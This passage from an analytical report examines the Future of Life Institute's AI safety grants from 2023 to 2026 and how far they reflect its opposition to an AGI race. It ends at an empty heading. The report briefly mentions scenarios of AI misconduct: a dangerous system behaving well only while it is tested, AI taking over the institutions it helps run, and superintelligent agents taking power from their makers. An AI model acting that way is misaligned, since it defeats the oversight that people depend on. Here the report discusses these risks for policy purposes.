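The Berkeley grant went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that gives university research groups free services and support. The Center for Human-Compatible AI aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems. Its founder and best-known member, Stuart Russell, shares much of FLI's view and backed both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. The grant, however, supported research. Open Philanthropy gave the same collaboration $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing. Grantable, a database of grants,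 also lists $365,000 from FLI for this work in 2024.

FLI gave $150,000 to the Collective Intelligence Project for its "alignment assemblies", part of an effort to learn the public's values and build them into AI governance. The project wants to direct technology towards the common good, a goal that does not require slowing its development. The Ford Foundation gave the project $100,000 in core support the same year.

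The Oxford China Policy Lab, a non-partisan research group, received $252,000 for general support. It studies how to reduce the global risks of US-China competition, especially in AI. This is the 2023 grant with the clearest connection to FLI's argument about racing, although people who expect the competition to continue also have good reason to make it less dangerous.

### Six designs for governing AGI

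In February 2024 FLI opened two calls under its Futures Program, which explores how people might reach good outcomes from new technology. Jones (2024) announced that each winner would receive $15,000 to use as they saw fit. One call was for designs of trustworthy global institutions or mechanisms to govern advanced AI in the near future.

The two calls drew 130 entrants from 39 countries. In July the Future of Life Institute (2024) named 16 winners, at a total cost of $240,000. Six of them won in the call on institutions:

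| Researcher | Proposed design |
|---|---|
| Justin Bullock, University of Washington | A global agency to manage AGI projects |
| Katharina Zuegel, Forum on Information and Democracy | A "Fair Trade AI" mechanism to make AGI ethical and trustworthy |
| Haydn Belfield, University of Cambridge | An international AI agency and a "CERN for AI", to centralise and monitor AGI development |
| José Villalobos Ruiz, Institute for Law & AI | A treaty prohibiting misaligned AGI |
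| Joel Christoph, European University Institute | An international organisation to regulate and monitor AGI development |
| Joshua Tan, Metagov and University of Oxford | A network of publicly funded laboratories for safe AGI |

FLI announced these designs before the researchers had finished them, so it described their subjects but reported no findings. Only Villalobos Ruiz proposed a prohibition, which would apply only to misaligned AGI. The other five designs would manage, certify, monitor or build AGI. Tan proposed public laboratories that would try to develop it.

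The treaty is the closest of the six to FLI's own demands. FLI's announcement does not specify the treaty's terms, but any ban on misaligned AGI has to define what it forbids, establish who enforces it and give the US and China a reason to join.

Whether the treaty is a modest safety rule or a general ban on AGI depends on when inspectors judge a system and who has to prove whether it is safe. If they test it after training, a dangerous system may already exist, and it might behave well during the test. If they have to approve it before training, they need evidence that it will be aligned, which nobody can yet provide. The treaty would then ban all AGI until someone found a way to show that it was safe. This would be stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence, which would let companies build AGI.

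Treaties bind governments, so each member would have to police the companies on its own territory, and the other members would want an independent check. An agency like the one Belfield describes could monitor large training runs and report violations. Punishing a violator would be harder. The other members could stop selling it advanced chips, but today that would hurt China much more than the US, because US companies design most of those chips.

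Both countries would have some reason to join, since neither wants an AGI that escapes its control. But under a narrow definition of alignment, an AGI that faithfully obeyed the Chinese Communist Party could count as aligned, and so could one that obeyed the Pentagon. The treaty would then protect each country from accidents but not from the other's success, and both would still want to build an aligned AGI first. A broader definition, requiring AGI to serve everyone, would deal with that problem but would be much harder to agree on.

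Belfield's "CERN for AI," funded by a $15,000 grant, suggests a way to end the race between the US and China to develop AGI. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries pay for and use together. If the US and China developed AGI only in a joint laboratory, each could watch the other's scientists and share the results. This would require diplomacy, however, because the US would have to give up its lead and both countries would have to stop secret work elsewhere.

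### AI and the UN's development goals

In the other call, FLI asked researchers to assess and predict how AI would affect the UN's Sustainable Development Goals on poverty, health, energy and climate. Ten projects shared $150,000. Nicholas Ngepah in South Africa and Patrick Owoche in Kenya would study whether AI could reduce maternal deaths. Andrés García-Suaza in Colombia would study AI's effect on jobs and poverty, and Marko Grobelnik in Slovenia proposed an AI-driven observatory to combat poverty. As with the grants on global institutions, FLI announced the subjects before the projects had results.

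Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures Program, said that people could already get most of AI's benefits from systems that address specific problems. Tegmark and Aguirre make the same argument for tool AI. If specialised systems can save mothers' lives, people lose less by waiting for AGI. But ten short studies cannot test this argument, because that would require comparing what specialised and general systems could each achieve. Any funder interested in development could have paid for the same work.

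### Keeping AI from concentrating power

FLI's largest call for proposals of 2024, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, addressed the danger that AI will give a few people or organisations most of the world's power. It describes three ways this could end. Governments could use AI for surveillance and propaganda until democracy collapsed. A few companies could become monopolies more powerful than elected governments. Or AI systems could take over the institutions they had been helping people run, leaving no human in charge.

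FLI offered between $1 million and $4 million in total, for projects of up to three years, and expected typical grants of $100,000 to $500,000. Outside experts reviewed the proposals. FLI made 13 awards but does not give the amounts in its description of the programme. If the total stayed within $4 million, the average award was at most about $308,000.

Several grants funded journalism. CalMatters and The Markup planned to investigate who controls AI development and track AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* would publish articles on how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military.

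In one project, the Institute for Security and Technology, working with the Institute for Law & AI, would write a framework to help American antitrust agencies decide when to take national security into account. A large AI company facing an antitrust case could argue that weakening the company would help China. FLI considers the existing guidance inadequate, and without a clear standard, appealing to the race with China might protect companies from rules that would otherwise apply to them.

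Other awards were more technical. The Center for AI Safety planned to issue its own call for research on safeguards that users cannot easily remove from models they download. These would make open release less dangerous, and open release is one way to spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies. OpenMined planned to build a prototype in which publishers keep their data on their own computers and are paid each time an AI system queries it. FLI describes these projects as plans and lists no results in its programme description.

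FLI does not consider open release a sufficient remedy. It argues that technology companies became very powerful despite open alternatives to most of their core products. It also discouraged proposals that treated "democratization" as simply making AI widely available, and proposals that played down AI's rapid progress or the need for safety.

This call is in some tension with the one on institutions, because a single world laboratory for AGI would itself concentrate a great deal of power, even if many governments shared control of it. FLI was evidently aware of the problem, since it invited work on how to share the governance of AI among more people without spreading dangerous systems. None of the projects described above fully solves this problem, which is a serious one for anyone who wants a global body to restrict AGI.

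Supporters of an AGI race could also have funded much of this work. For example, one of the 13 projects would build an index of how AI helps governments become more authoritarian, and Amodei wants democracies to lead mainly because he thinks AI could make dictatorship permanent. The index would cover established democracies as well as dictatorships, which fits FLI's view that no country should be trusted to win the race.

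### The US–China fellowships

FLI's PhD fellowships are the grant programme most directly linked to its position on China. FLI launched them in 2024 for research on reducing the risks that AI creates in US–China relations. The University of Vienna advertised them under Vitalik Buterin's name, which FLI has since dropped from the title.

Fellows receive much the same support as FLI's technical PhD fellows, including a stipend of $40,000 a year in the US, UK or Canada, according to FLI's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*. FLI also refunds shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five universities.

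The first fellows, in 2025, were Kayla Blomquist at Oxford, John Ferguson at Cambridge and Ruofei Wang at the University of Southern Denmark. Kristy Loke at King's College London and Oskar Galeev at Johns Hopkins followed in 2026. None of the five universities is Chinese. Paying all five fellows the full stipend for five years would cost FLI $1 million. FLI's halt to fellowship applications in autumn 2026 also covers this programme.

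FLI's description of the programme includes no rule on independence from the two governments or from AI companies, and no condition like the one for technical fellows on joining companies that race to build AGI. Some safeguard would be useful, since a scholar of Chinese policy may need the Chinese government's permission to do research in China, and one who hopes for a job in Washington may have reasons to avoid certain conclusions.

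The research agenda starts from the first step in Tegmark's argument, that countries in a race will cut corners on safety. FLI wants to know what conditions would prevent this, which institutions would suit the two countries, and whether third countries could help. It mentions treaties, technical standards, informal norms and non-binding agreements.

FLI cites a 2024 study by Ding that gives some grounds for hope. It found that contacts between scientists influenced whether the US shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals. A country benefits if its enemy's weapons are secure against accidents, and the US would similarly benefit if Chinese companies could control their AI. But FLI also cites an argument by Vaynman and Volpe (2023) that countries are unlikely to agree on arms control for military AI, because it will probably look the same as civilian AI. Inspectors who find a building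 full of chips cannot easily tell what the army uses them for.

A cap on computation for all AI, like Aguirre's, would avoid the need to tell the two apart, but it would require inspectors to enter military data centres, which both governments would resist. FLI's position determined the subject of this programme, but the fellows are free to conclude that no agreement is possible.

The fellowships' timing is harder to reconcile with FLI's other views, because a student who starts a five-year PhD in 2025 will finish around 2030, by which time FLI fears somebody may already have built AGI. The fellowships make more sense as a way to train advisers for a long negotiation than as a source of quick answers.

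### Hardware for checking an agreement

FLI also funded the tools that an agreement would need. In 2024 it contributed $1 million to a round of grants on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices built into or around AI chips that could make the chips follow agreed rules. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $493,000 from FLI for the University of Southern California, $254,000 for Oregon State University, $209,000 for two universities in Massachusetts, and small sums for Mila and the Center for AI Safety. Tallinn gave $2.7 million to companies in the same round. Including the $1.45 million it paid Mithril Security that year, FLI spent about $2.5 million on hardware, roughly 27 times what it spent on the six institution designs.

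Depending on who set the rules, such hardware could help inspectors verify a treaty between the US and China, or it could help the US stop Chinese companies from using smuggled chips. This second use would support the strategy that FLI opposes.

### A test case in Washington

The Federation of American Scientists is a useful case for judging how much FLI's opposition to an AGI race affected whom it funded. Scientists founded it in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, and it now advises policymakers on security and technology. Its audience includes officials who would have to approve any limit on American AI, many of whom worry more about falling behind China.

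FLI gave the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) $1.5 million for an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear deterrence, biotechnology, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. The federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) describes research, fellowships, and workshops for experts and officials, with a summit planned in Washington for 2026. Grantable lists $750,000 from FLI in 2024, presumably the first half of the grant.

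The federation took no position on racing when it announced the grant. Its chief executive, Daniel Correa, wanted people's ability to manage AI to grow along with the technology. Jon Wolfsthal, who runs its work on global risk, said he wanted "all perspectives in the room" and hoped to get the most good out of AI as well as prevent harm. Only Tegmark, in the same announcement, said AI's power was growing "unchecked".

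Correa's view resembles the "wisdom race" that Tegmark described in 2018, and the Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* still lists winning that race as the goal of FLI's grants. FLI may also have had a tactical reason, since security officials are more likely to listen to the federation than to a group known for wanting to stop AI, and officials who learn how AI could cause a nuclear war may become more open to limits. That would be a sensible use of the money for an opponent of racing, but there is no sign that FLI required the federation to argue for limits.

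Other funders value this kind of work too. In 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Federation of American Scientists* described a two-year grant to study whether new technology could find mobile nuclear launchers. These launchers are hard to destroy because they are hard to find. If an enemy could track them, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be tempted to strike first, a concern that doesn't depend on any view about AGI.

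### The other institutional grants of 2024

FLI gave even more to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new nonprofit that promotes research, advises on policy and brings people in the field together. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million for general support, of which $1.5 million appears on FLI's 2024 tax return. The association wants AI systems to be "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Taken literally, this standard would rule out AGI for now, because nobody can guarantee that. The standard is therefore compatible with FLI's opposition to an AGI race, though the association's stated mission does not mention races.

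Encode, a group of young people who lobby and campaign on AI, received $250,000 for general support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025). FLI had already helped it place articles and interviews in 2023. Encode wants "human-centered" AI to fulfil its potential, which is compatible with either faster or slower development.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025), the Tarbell programme received $150,000 to pay established journalists for original reporting on the harms of AI. Suggested subjects include the inner workings of AI companies and their lobbying. Such reporting may help FLI's cause by making the public more suspicious of the industry, but journalists who do their job properly will sometimes report things FLI dislikes.

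The Elders, a group of former leaders whom Nelson Mandela brought together in 2007, has closer ties to FLI's campaign. FLI funded its "Long-View Leadership" project, which urges leaders to weigh long-term risks as well as current problems. Mary Robinson, then the group's chair, wrote an article for *Le Monde* with Tegmark and later signed the Statement on Superintelligence. FLI's *2024 Grants* also lists support for Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies what very advanced AI would do to the economy.

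### The grants by group

The table covers the grants from these two years, except for nuclear research that FLI had already promised to fund. It includes two probable transfers to related organisations in 2023. Some choices are debatable. For example, the ten studies on development are more about AI's effects than its governance.

| Group | Main recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | FAR AI, Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, Center for Human-Compatible AI | $4.6 million |
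| Governance | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Federation of American Scientists, chip research, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the two $15,000 calls | $7.4 million, plus the US–China fellowships, the call on concentrated power and Korinek's research |
| Public engagement | Center for Humane Technology, Foresight Institute, Encode, Tarbell | $1.2 million, plus The Elders |
| Other risks | University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, Wise Ancestors | $0.5 million |
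| Related organisations | Lightcone Foundation, Improve the News | About $8.6 million |

A funder with no objection to an AGI race could have made all the technical safety grants, since companies that intend to build AGI also need to know how to control it. The same is true of most of the governance grants and of the journalism grants. In 2026 Moskovitz supported seven of FLI's 2023 recipients through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $1,246,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab. He also gave $480,000 to PauseAI's global organisation that year, so he is an imperfect example of a funder comfortable with a race.

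The US–China fellowships and the institution designs are the programmes most clearly shaped by FLI's stance, but FLI's 2018 grant to Allan Dafoe, made before it opposed building AGI, was a precedent for both. The only grant whose stated aim was to prohibit any kind of AGI was the $15,000 for Villalobos Ruiz's treaty, about a thousandth of the sums listed in the first four rows.

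## Grants and campaigns to win public support for limits on AI, 2025–2026

In 2025 FLI began to fund organised public pressure. In most of its earlier calls for proposals, it had asked researchers how to make AI safe or how countries might govern it. In the new calls, it invited unions, churches, parents and activists to mobilise their own communities. The winners included groups campaigning for a halt to the most powerful AI. FLI had not funded such groups in 2023, although Tallinn had.

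### Why FLI wanted a movement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained its reasoning in *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a call for proposals worth up to $5 million. It believes many lawmakers already understand the dangers of an "out-of-control race" but doubt their voters care. They therefore feel little pressure to act, while technology companies lobby them heavily. FLI points to polls that show widespread public concern, and thinks lawmakers underestimate it because nobody has organised the people who feel it. It also calls the debate "something of a closed shop", limited to a few technology executives, policymakers and think tanks.

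A broad coalition could sway legislators whom another letter from AI researchers could not. A Republican senator may pay more attention to evangelical pastors at home than to a computer scientist at Berkeley, and a Democrat may listen to a union. If both hear similar demands from their own supporters, they can vote the same way for different reasons. This is probably why FLI promised to prioritise "bipartisanship and inclusivity" and preferred applicants with long experience of the group they wanted to reach.

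The plan assumes that public concern about AI is strong enough to organise, although someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still vote on the cost of housing. It also assumes that people who organise around AI will ask for limits on AGI, although many of them are more worried about their jobs or their children's phones.

Applicants had until February 4, 2025 to send a short letter of intent. FLI planned to choose the winners in June, after outside experts had reviewed the full proposals. It offered $100,000 to $500,000 per project for up to three years, but committed only to the first year's funding. It wanted professional organisers, evidence from earlier campaigns, timetables and measurable goals. Large protests and social media campaigns with influencers were eligible. FLI was unlikely to pay the general costs of existing organisations or to support "overly partisan"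 projects.

FLI's view of AGI shaped this call more openly than it had the 2024 call on concentrated power. FLI wanted to strengthen a movement for a future in which advanced AI serves people as a tool, and it pointed applicants to its position on AI so they could judge whether their projects fitted. A group that wanted the US to build AGI before China would have had little reason to apply.

### The fourteen engagement projects

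FLI chose 14 projects. At the expected minimum, they would cost $1.4 million in total. If FLI kept to its budget, the average grant was at most about $357,000. Granted AI, a database for grant seekers, names several recipients.

Four projects concern work. Talk to the City is an online tool for finding out what large groups of people think, and one grantee would use it with labour unions. Blueprint for Free Speech would mobilise unions in Germany and Greece, including the German metalworkers' union IG Metall, against misuse of AI. The National Association of Voice Actors would hold a summit on AI and the creative economy. The Catalyst Project would train university students, and workers in fields that AI is disrupting, to build local organising networks.

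The project "Building Parent Power for AI Safety" would investigate worries about children's use of AI, then press legislators and companies to act. The Young People's Alliance would draft a bipartisan framework for AI and build a coalition of civil society groups. In Sacramento, California, the Economic Security Project would challenge big technology companies' dominance through policy fights, and another grantee would run an "AI Corporate Accountability Hub". A Buddhist initiative would identify which parts of the Buddhist world might take up AI safety.

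Three grant summaries concern the kind of AI that FLI most wants to prevent. FLI's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists $200,000 for the campaign group of that name, led by Holly Elmore, to spread the message that nobody should build powerful AI before people know how to make it safe. A second grantee works to prevent superintelligence and to make an international moratorium on training ever larger models seem normal. The third would raise awareness of strategic risks from superhuman AI.

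The first two grants would be hard to explain without FLI's opposition to an AGI race. The grant to PauseAI US is 13 times what FLI paid in 2024 for the design of a treaty against misaligned AGI.

Most of the other projects would make sense to a funder with no view on AGI, and some could work against FLI's case for tools. Voice actors fear programs that copy a human voice, but such a program does one job and stays under its user's control, so it counts as tool AI by Tegmark's definition. A union has similar reasons to resist software that lets one clerk do the work of five. FLI argues that people can get nearly all of AI's benefits from tools, but these allies see the tools as part of the problem. The coalition can probably hold together while its demands stay general, but it would come under more strain once somebody drafted a bill.

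One of the 14 projects has little to do with the public. INHR, which already works on international security, would run a dialogue between the US, China and the EU and make recommendations on military AI safety. It is the only project in the call that deals directly with China, and it addresses the government side of the race, which grassroots organising in America cannot reach.

### Three projects at a security think tank

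FLI appears to fund some groups whose views differ from its own. It has supported at least three projects by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank that works on nuclear command systems and cybersecurity. IST has also looked for ways to make the US more competitive with China in biotechnology, quantum technology and energy, according to its *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025).

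The Future of Life Institute lists the antitrust project under the call on concentrated power. In *AI Antitrust and National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asks when risks to national security should affect a court's choice of remedy against an AI company that has broken competition law. Breaking up the company or making it share data with competitors could disrupt systems or oversight that matter for national security. IST does not want to change the test for whether a company broke the law, takes no position on the best structure for the AI market, and does not suggest that companies important to defence should escape scrutiny.

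Antitrust action against AI companies is awkward for an opponent of both concentrated power and racing. Breaking up a dominant company spreads power, but it may also create several companies that race each other, and forced data sharing could help weaker laboratories catch up. IST's framework might therefore be useful to FLI, though its purpose is to reconcile competition law with security, and it could just as easily serve a government that wants strong American AI companies.

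The Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) second project came from the engagement call. *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes lessons, discussion guides and short videos that pastors and imams can adapt. In its first year the project covers non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, near the technology industry. IST and its partner, AI and Faith, also plan an online hub to show people where they can comment on public policy. The materials cover AI safety, ethics and manipulation by AI, and the two organisations want communities to learn about AI's opportunities as well as its risks.

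The third project, the AI Risk Barometer, bears most directly on FLI's argument. IST, in partnership with FLI, is surveying American policymakers, military planners and technical experts about AGI and superintelligence. It is asking what they think would count as either, how soon they expect them, how they view the danger of losing control, and how much risk policymakers would accept for the benefits. The project follows the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who studied the odds of a catastrophic accident in a nuclear test during the Manhattan Project.

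Tegmark's argument from self-interest depends on what leaders believe about their chances of controlling AGI, and the survey covers some of the people whose beliefs matter. The results could help FLI if respondents are frightened, but they could also show that respondents would accept a fair chance of disaster to stay ahead of China. IST wants policies that reduce risk "without stifling innovation", and PauseAI US would not describe its own aims that way.

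FLI funds security-minded organizations, including one that has worked to strengthen America against China, though FLI did not pay for that work. FLI's influence shows in the subjects it supported, especially in the survey's attention to loss of control.

### More grants on concentrated power

FLI recommended $350,000 for the Peace Research and Education Program at New York University, with Marine Ragnet as the main investigator. FLI's *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025) doesn't state the grant's purpose, but the money probably also came from the call on concentrated power. FLI published the grant on July 9, 2025, a day after two others from that call. Only nine of the call's 13 awards have project summaries, so this grant could be one of the four without one.

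Ragnet's research also plausibly connects to FLI's concerns, although most of it would be worthwhile even if nobody ever built AGI. Portulans Institute's *Marine Ragnet* describes her work with researchers in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines on how communities can help oversee AI, and on whether poorer countries can control their own digital systems. In FLI's *Marine Ragnet*, she writes that AI spreads in such places without meaningful oversight, and that this foreshadows the difficulty of coordinating on more powerful AI.

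The two grants published the day before were $157,565 for the index of AI's role in authoritarianism (FLI's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*, 2025) and $350,000 for investigations into who controls AI (FLI's *CalMatters*, 2025). Three others in the same call show how broadly FLI interpreted its subject. Formation Research would estimate the chance that some power structure becomes "locked in" for a very long time, and test whether AI systems tend to bring this about. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, would simulate social media before an election to test defences against manipulation by AI. Another team would review mass surveillance laws and draw on research into terrorism and emergency powers to find where governments could most easily abuse AI.

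### Eight institutional grants

Outside its calls, FLI highlighted eight institutional grants in the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*. Five of them come to $3,646,000:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | General support | $1,950,000 |
| Institute for Family Studies | "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" | $550,000 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | "Unmasking AI" | $487,000 |
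| Foresight Institute | Expanding Existential Hope | $485,000 |
| Faith Matters Foundation | Organized Intelligence | $174,000 |

More than half of this went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. FLI has promised the association $3.8 million in total, including an earlier grant of $1.85 million, according to its records. The association works mainly with researchers and policymakers, so the largest of these five grants was not for mass campaigning.

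The grant to the Institute for Family Studies fits the coalition strategy much better. This think tank studies marriage, parenting and children's well-being, which are important subjects to American conservatives. FLI's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) describes a project to guide AI development so that it protects human and family interests, and says the institute's research attracts respect "from across the ideological spectrum". A family group can speak with some authority about chatbots that act as friends to children, but its standing on how much computation a developer may use is less obvious. Legislators might also fully address its concerns with age limits and parental controls.

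The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom in London, is investigating the AI industry's relations with governments and its possible threats to society and security. FLI's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) states that the initiative aims to influence policy and regulation, and that FLI has no editorial control over the reporting. Reporters can meet both terms because investigations often lead to new rules. But the title "Unmasking AI" implies that there is something to unmask, and readers may reasonably want to know who funded the reporting.

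FLI's *Foresight Institute* (2026) reports a further grant for Existential Hope, to involve more people around the world in describing good futures and ways to reach them. Foresight promotes new technologies, so it is not an obvious ally for people who want to stop one. The project helps FLI's campaign in one respect, because a movement that only forbids things tends to have trouble keeping supporters. But the grant's purpose doesn't require a future without AGI, and someone who wants AGI as soon as possible could also describe a hopeful future.

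The Faith Matters grant supports Organized Intelligence, a Utah-based initiative on the ethical, social and spiritual implications of AI, including what it means to be human when a machine imitates human intelligence. FLI's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) describes the initiative as bringing together Latter-day Saints, while the yearly overview describes a broader "faith-informed" gathering of people from around the world. In 2026, FLI made another grant for the initiative's next conference.

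The remaining three institutional grants went to HITRECORD, CARMA and the Talos Fellowship. HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's company, produces digital content about the opportunities and risks of AI for a general audience. CARMA, which received general support, does research and advocacy to lower the risks of AI that transforms society. The Talos Fellowship prepares people for careers in European AI policy and supports them. Its focus on "safe and responsible AI deployment" implies that companies will deploy AI, and any funder who prefers regulated AI to unregulated AI could have supported it.

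FLI planned to decide on the engagement grants in June 2025, but it did not publish the individual records for PauseAI US and another media project until May 2026, or those for several institutional grants until that July. Outsiders therefore had to wait most of a year to see what some of this campaign cost.

### Paying people to talk about AI

The other media project that FLI published in May 2026 is a $250,000 grant to get storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media. Romain Vakilitabar leads the project with help from three other organisations, according to FLI's *AI Narrative Project* (2026). The grant is not among the 14 engagement projects, so FLI may have made it separately.

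FLI also supports individual creators through its Digital Media Accelerator. It seeks people who have an audience or a strong idea for reaching a new one, and prefers those who will cover AI safety regularly. It might pay for YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter on safety research, or a few episodes on jobs by someone who usually talks about education. Successful applicants must disclose FLI's support to their audience in a way that suits the platform.

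The disclosure rule is a safeguard, but it does not make the content independent. In September 2026 FLI gave priority to the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to change course, the harms and incidents that advanced AI has caused, and the possibility of losing control of it. A creator who expects more money next year has some reason to choose frightening stories over reassuring ones. In its arrangement with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, by contrast, FLI picked a broad subject and explicitly gave up control of the reporting.

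The programme is closer to advertising than to a research grant, although a good explainer on AI may be more informative than an advertisement. Its purpose clearly comes from FLI's opposition to an AGI race. The programme's description begins with companies "recklessly racing" to AGI and offers controllable tool AI as the alternative.

### Religious groups and their red lines

FLI stated its coalition strategy most clearly in its 2026 *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, which sought projects "tackling the challenges posed by the AGI race". It offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. Applications closed on February 2, and FLI planned to decide in May. FLI favoured projects that could have an effect within a year, which fits its expectation that AGI will arrive soon better than five-year fellowships do.

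FLI thinks religious leaders can provide moral leadership that companies in an AGI race do not. It also thinks most clergy know too little about AI to advise their communities. It sees existing work as ranging from local leaders answering practical questions about chatbots to denominations issuing general statements, and it wanted projects that connect the two.

Its arguments were chosen for the audience. It discussed how believers should respond to people in Silicon Valley who want to build an "AI god", and to the concentration of power in small, largely secular groups in the US and China. It also discussed the dignity of work, the danger that AI companions will replace human relationships, and the freedom of a religious community to refuse a technology. People can share all of these concerns without accepting any forecast about AGI.

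Every proposal also had to identify "red lines", moral limits that nobody should cross. FLI let each group choose its own but offered examples. One was a May 2025 letter to the US president in which evangelical leaders supported rapid work on AI tools for curing disease but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Tegmark and Aguirre draw almost the same distinction between tools and AGI.

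FLI chose 16 projects, an average of at most $93,750 each if it kept to its budget. Eleven are Christian, counting the Latter-day Saints. Two are Muslim, one is Jewish, one is Hindu, and one works with both Christian and Muslim leaders in Africa.

Some projects are mainly educational. Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, would write a course for pastors on the spiritual and psychological dangers of "social AI". The Gospel Coalition, a large evangelical website, would discuss theologically sound uses of AI in a podcast and at its conferences. A Reform Jewish project would inform rabbis and look for partners in other faiths. These projects may lead people to use AI more carefully without leading them to oppose AGI.

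Other projects aim at public declarations. Islamic scholars from across the Middle East and North Africa would agree on principles for AI, and a project in India would seek a consensus statement from Hindu and wider Indian perspectives. The organisers in Utah would work towards a "Magna Carta of AI" and a council of several faiths. New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, would hold an event in Washington to unite Catholics against "inhuman powerful AI". In the project with the widest reach, a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries would set its own red lines and try to influence global rules.

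These declarations could carry weight, since an American senator cannot easily dismiss them as the worries of a few AI researchers. But they would be weaker evidence of what religious people think than they might appear, because FLI made red lines a condition of the money, suggested some, and asked applicants to check that they agreed with its position. If FLI later cites the results as evidence that the world's religions want limits, it will be citing work it commissioned. A survey of ordinary believers, which the call also allowed, would be more informative.

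Recipients also could not use the grants for lobbying as US law defines it, for supporting political candidates, or for advocacy unrelated to AI. A church group, for example, could use the money to teach its members why it opposes superintelligence, but it would need other funds to press a legislator to vote for a particular bill.

### FLI's own campaigns

FLI also runs its own campaigns, including the Pro-Human AI Declaration and "Protect What's Human", which it lists among its communications projects, separately from its grantmaking. Their titles use the same language as the family and religious grants. "Pro-human" is a useful phrase for a coalition because almost nobody is against it, and a trade unionist, a bishop and a computer scientist can each take it to mean something different, though a law would have to be more precise.

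Other parts of FLI's work address people who already follow the subject. Aguirre's study *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent agents would take power from their makers instead of giving it to them, which challenges the main reason for wanting to win a race. FLI says seven experts judged the safety practices of nine leading developers of general-purpose AI for the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. Such an index puts pressure on companies to compete on safety while they keep building, so it can be useful to customers and regulators who don't support a prohibition.

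FLI also adjusts its message for governments. It told the Trump administration that its proposals would protect the presidency from a loss of control over AI, keep AI free of ideological agendas and protect American workers. The first point adapts Tegmark's argument about self-interest to the president.

FLI's grants and campaigns are not always easy to tell apart. FLI says it has supported religious projects through contracts as well as grants, and a creator it pays to make videos does much the same job as an advertising agency. A count of grants alone would also miss a large part of what FLI spends on persuasion. According to the accounts, it spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025. Its public engagement grants with known amounts come to about $2.5 million, though the total would be about $7.3 million if the engagement call used its whole budget.

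### Whether the coalition can win limits on AGI

In FLI's October 2025 poll, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to build superintelligence until it is safe. This is poor evidence that the grants worked, because FLI had planned to choose the engagement projects only in June, and IST did not announce its religious project until the end of October. The poll does show that there was support to organise. Better evidence would be more people ranking AI among the issues that decide their vote, or lawmakers changing their estimate of how much their voters care. FLI asked applicants for measurable goals, but its project summaries report no changes in opinion and no laws passed with the grants' help.

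The coalition may well win protection for children, rules on AI at work and limits on copying people's voices before it wins a cap on training, because these measures have obvious beneficiaries who can describe the harm. A cap on training would protect everybody from an event that has not happened. Early victories could give the groups experience and make them willing to support FLI's larger demand, but they could also satisfy most members, who would then stop campaigning.

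Another difficulty is that only one of FLI's engagement and religious projects, INHR's dialogue, singles out China, though they reach Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia as well as the US. An American nonprofit could hardly organise grassroots pressure in China. Persuading Americans is useful whatever China does if Tegmark is right that each government has a selfish reason to stop. Otherwise, American voters might accept a limit only once China had agreed to one, and a larger movement in the US would not produce that agreement.

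### The grants by group

The table covers the grants from 2025 and 2026, including the technical fellowships. It also includes three grants from the 2024 call on concentrated power, whose amounts the 2023–2024 table left out. Some placements are debatable. For instance, IST's survey may also change what officials think.

| Group | Main recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Five new PhD fellows | Up to $1 million in stipends, plus tuition and research costs |
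| Governance | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Peace Research and Education Program, Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative | $2.5 million, plus CARMA, the Talos Fellowship, INHR's dialogue and IST's antitrust and survey projects |
| Public engagement | Institute for Family Studies, Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Foresight Institute, CalMatters, AI Narrative Project, PauseAI US, Faith Matters Foundation | $2.5 million, plus the other engagement projects, the religious call, HITRECORD and the creators |
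| Other risks | None identified | – |
| Related organisations | None reported for 2025 | – |

Funding for public engagement grew most, from $1.2 million in 2023 and 2024 to potentially nearly $9 million, if FLI spent the full budgets of the engagement and religious calls. Funding for technical safety seems to have shrunk from $4.6 million to a handful of fellowships, though a few projects in the call on concentrated power are also technical.

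This comparison is far from complete, because the grants with known amounts cover less than a fifth of the $26.7 million that FLI recorded as grants in 2025. Even if FLI had paid out the full budgets of both the engagement call and the call on concentrated power that year, the total would still be under half. Some of the remainder went to CARMA, HITRECORD and other recipients in the table, and some may have gone into a donor-advised fund for later use. A few large research grants among the rest could change the comparison considerably.

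## Objections from the donor and from other critics

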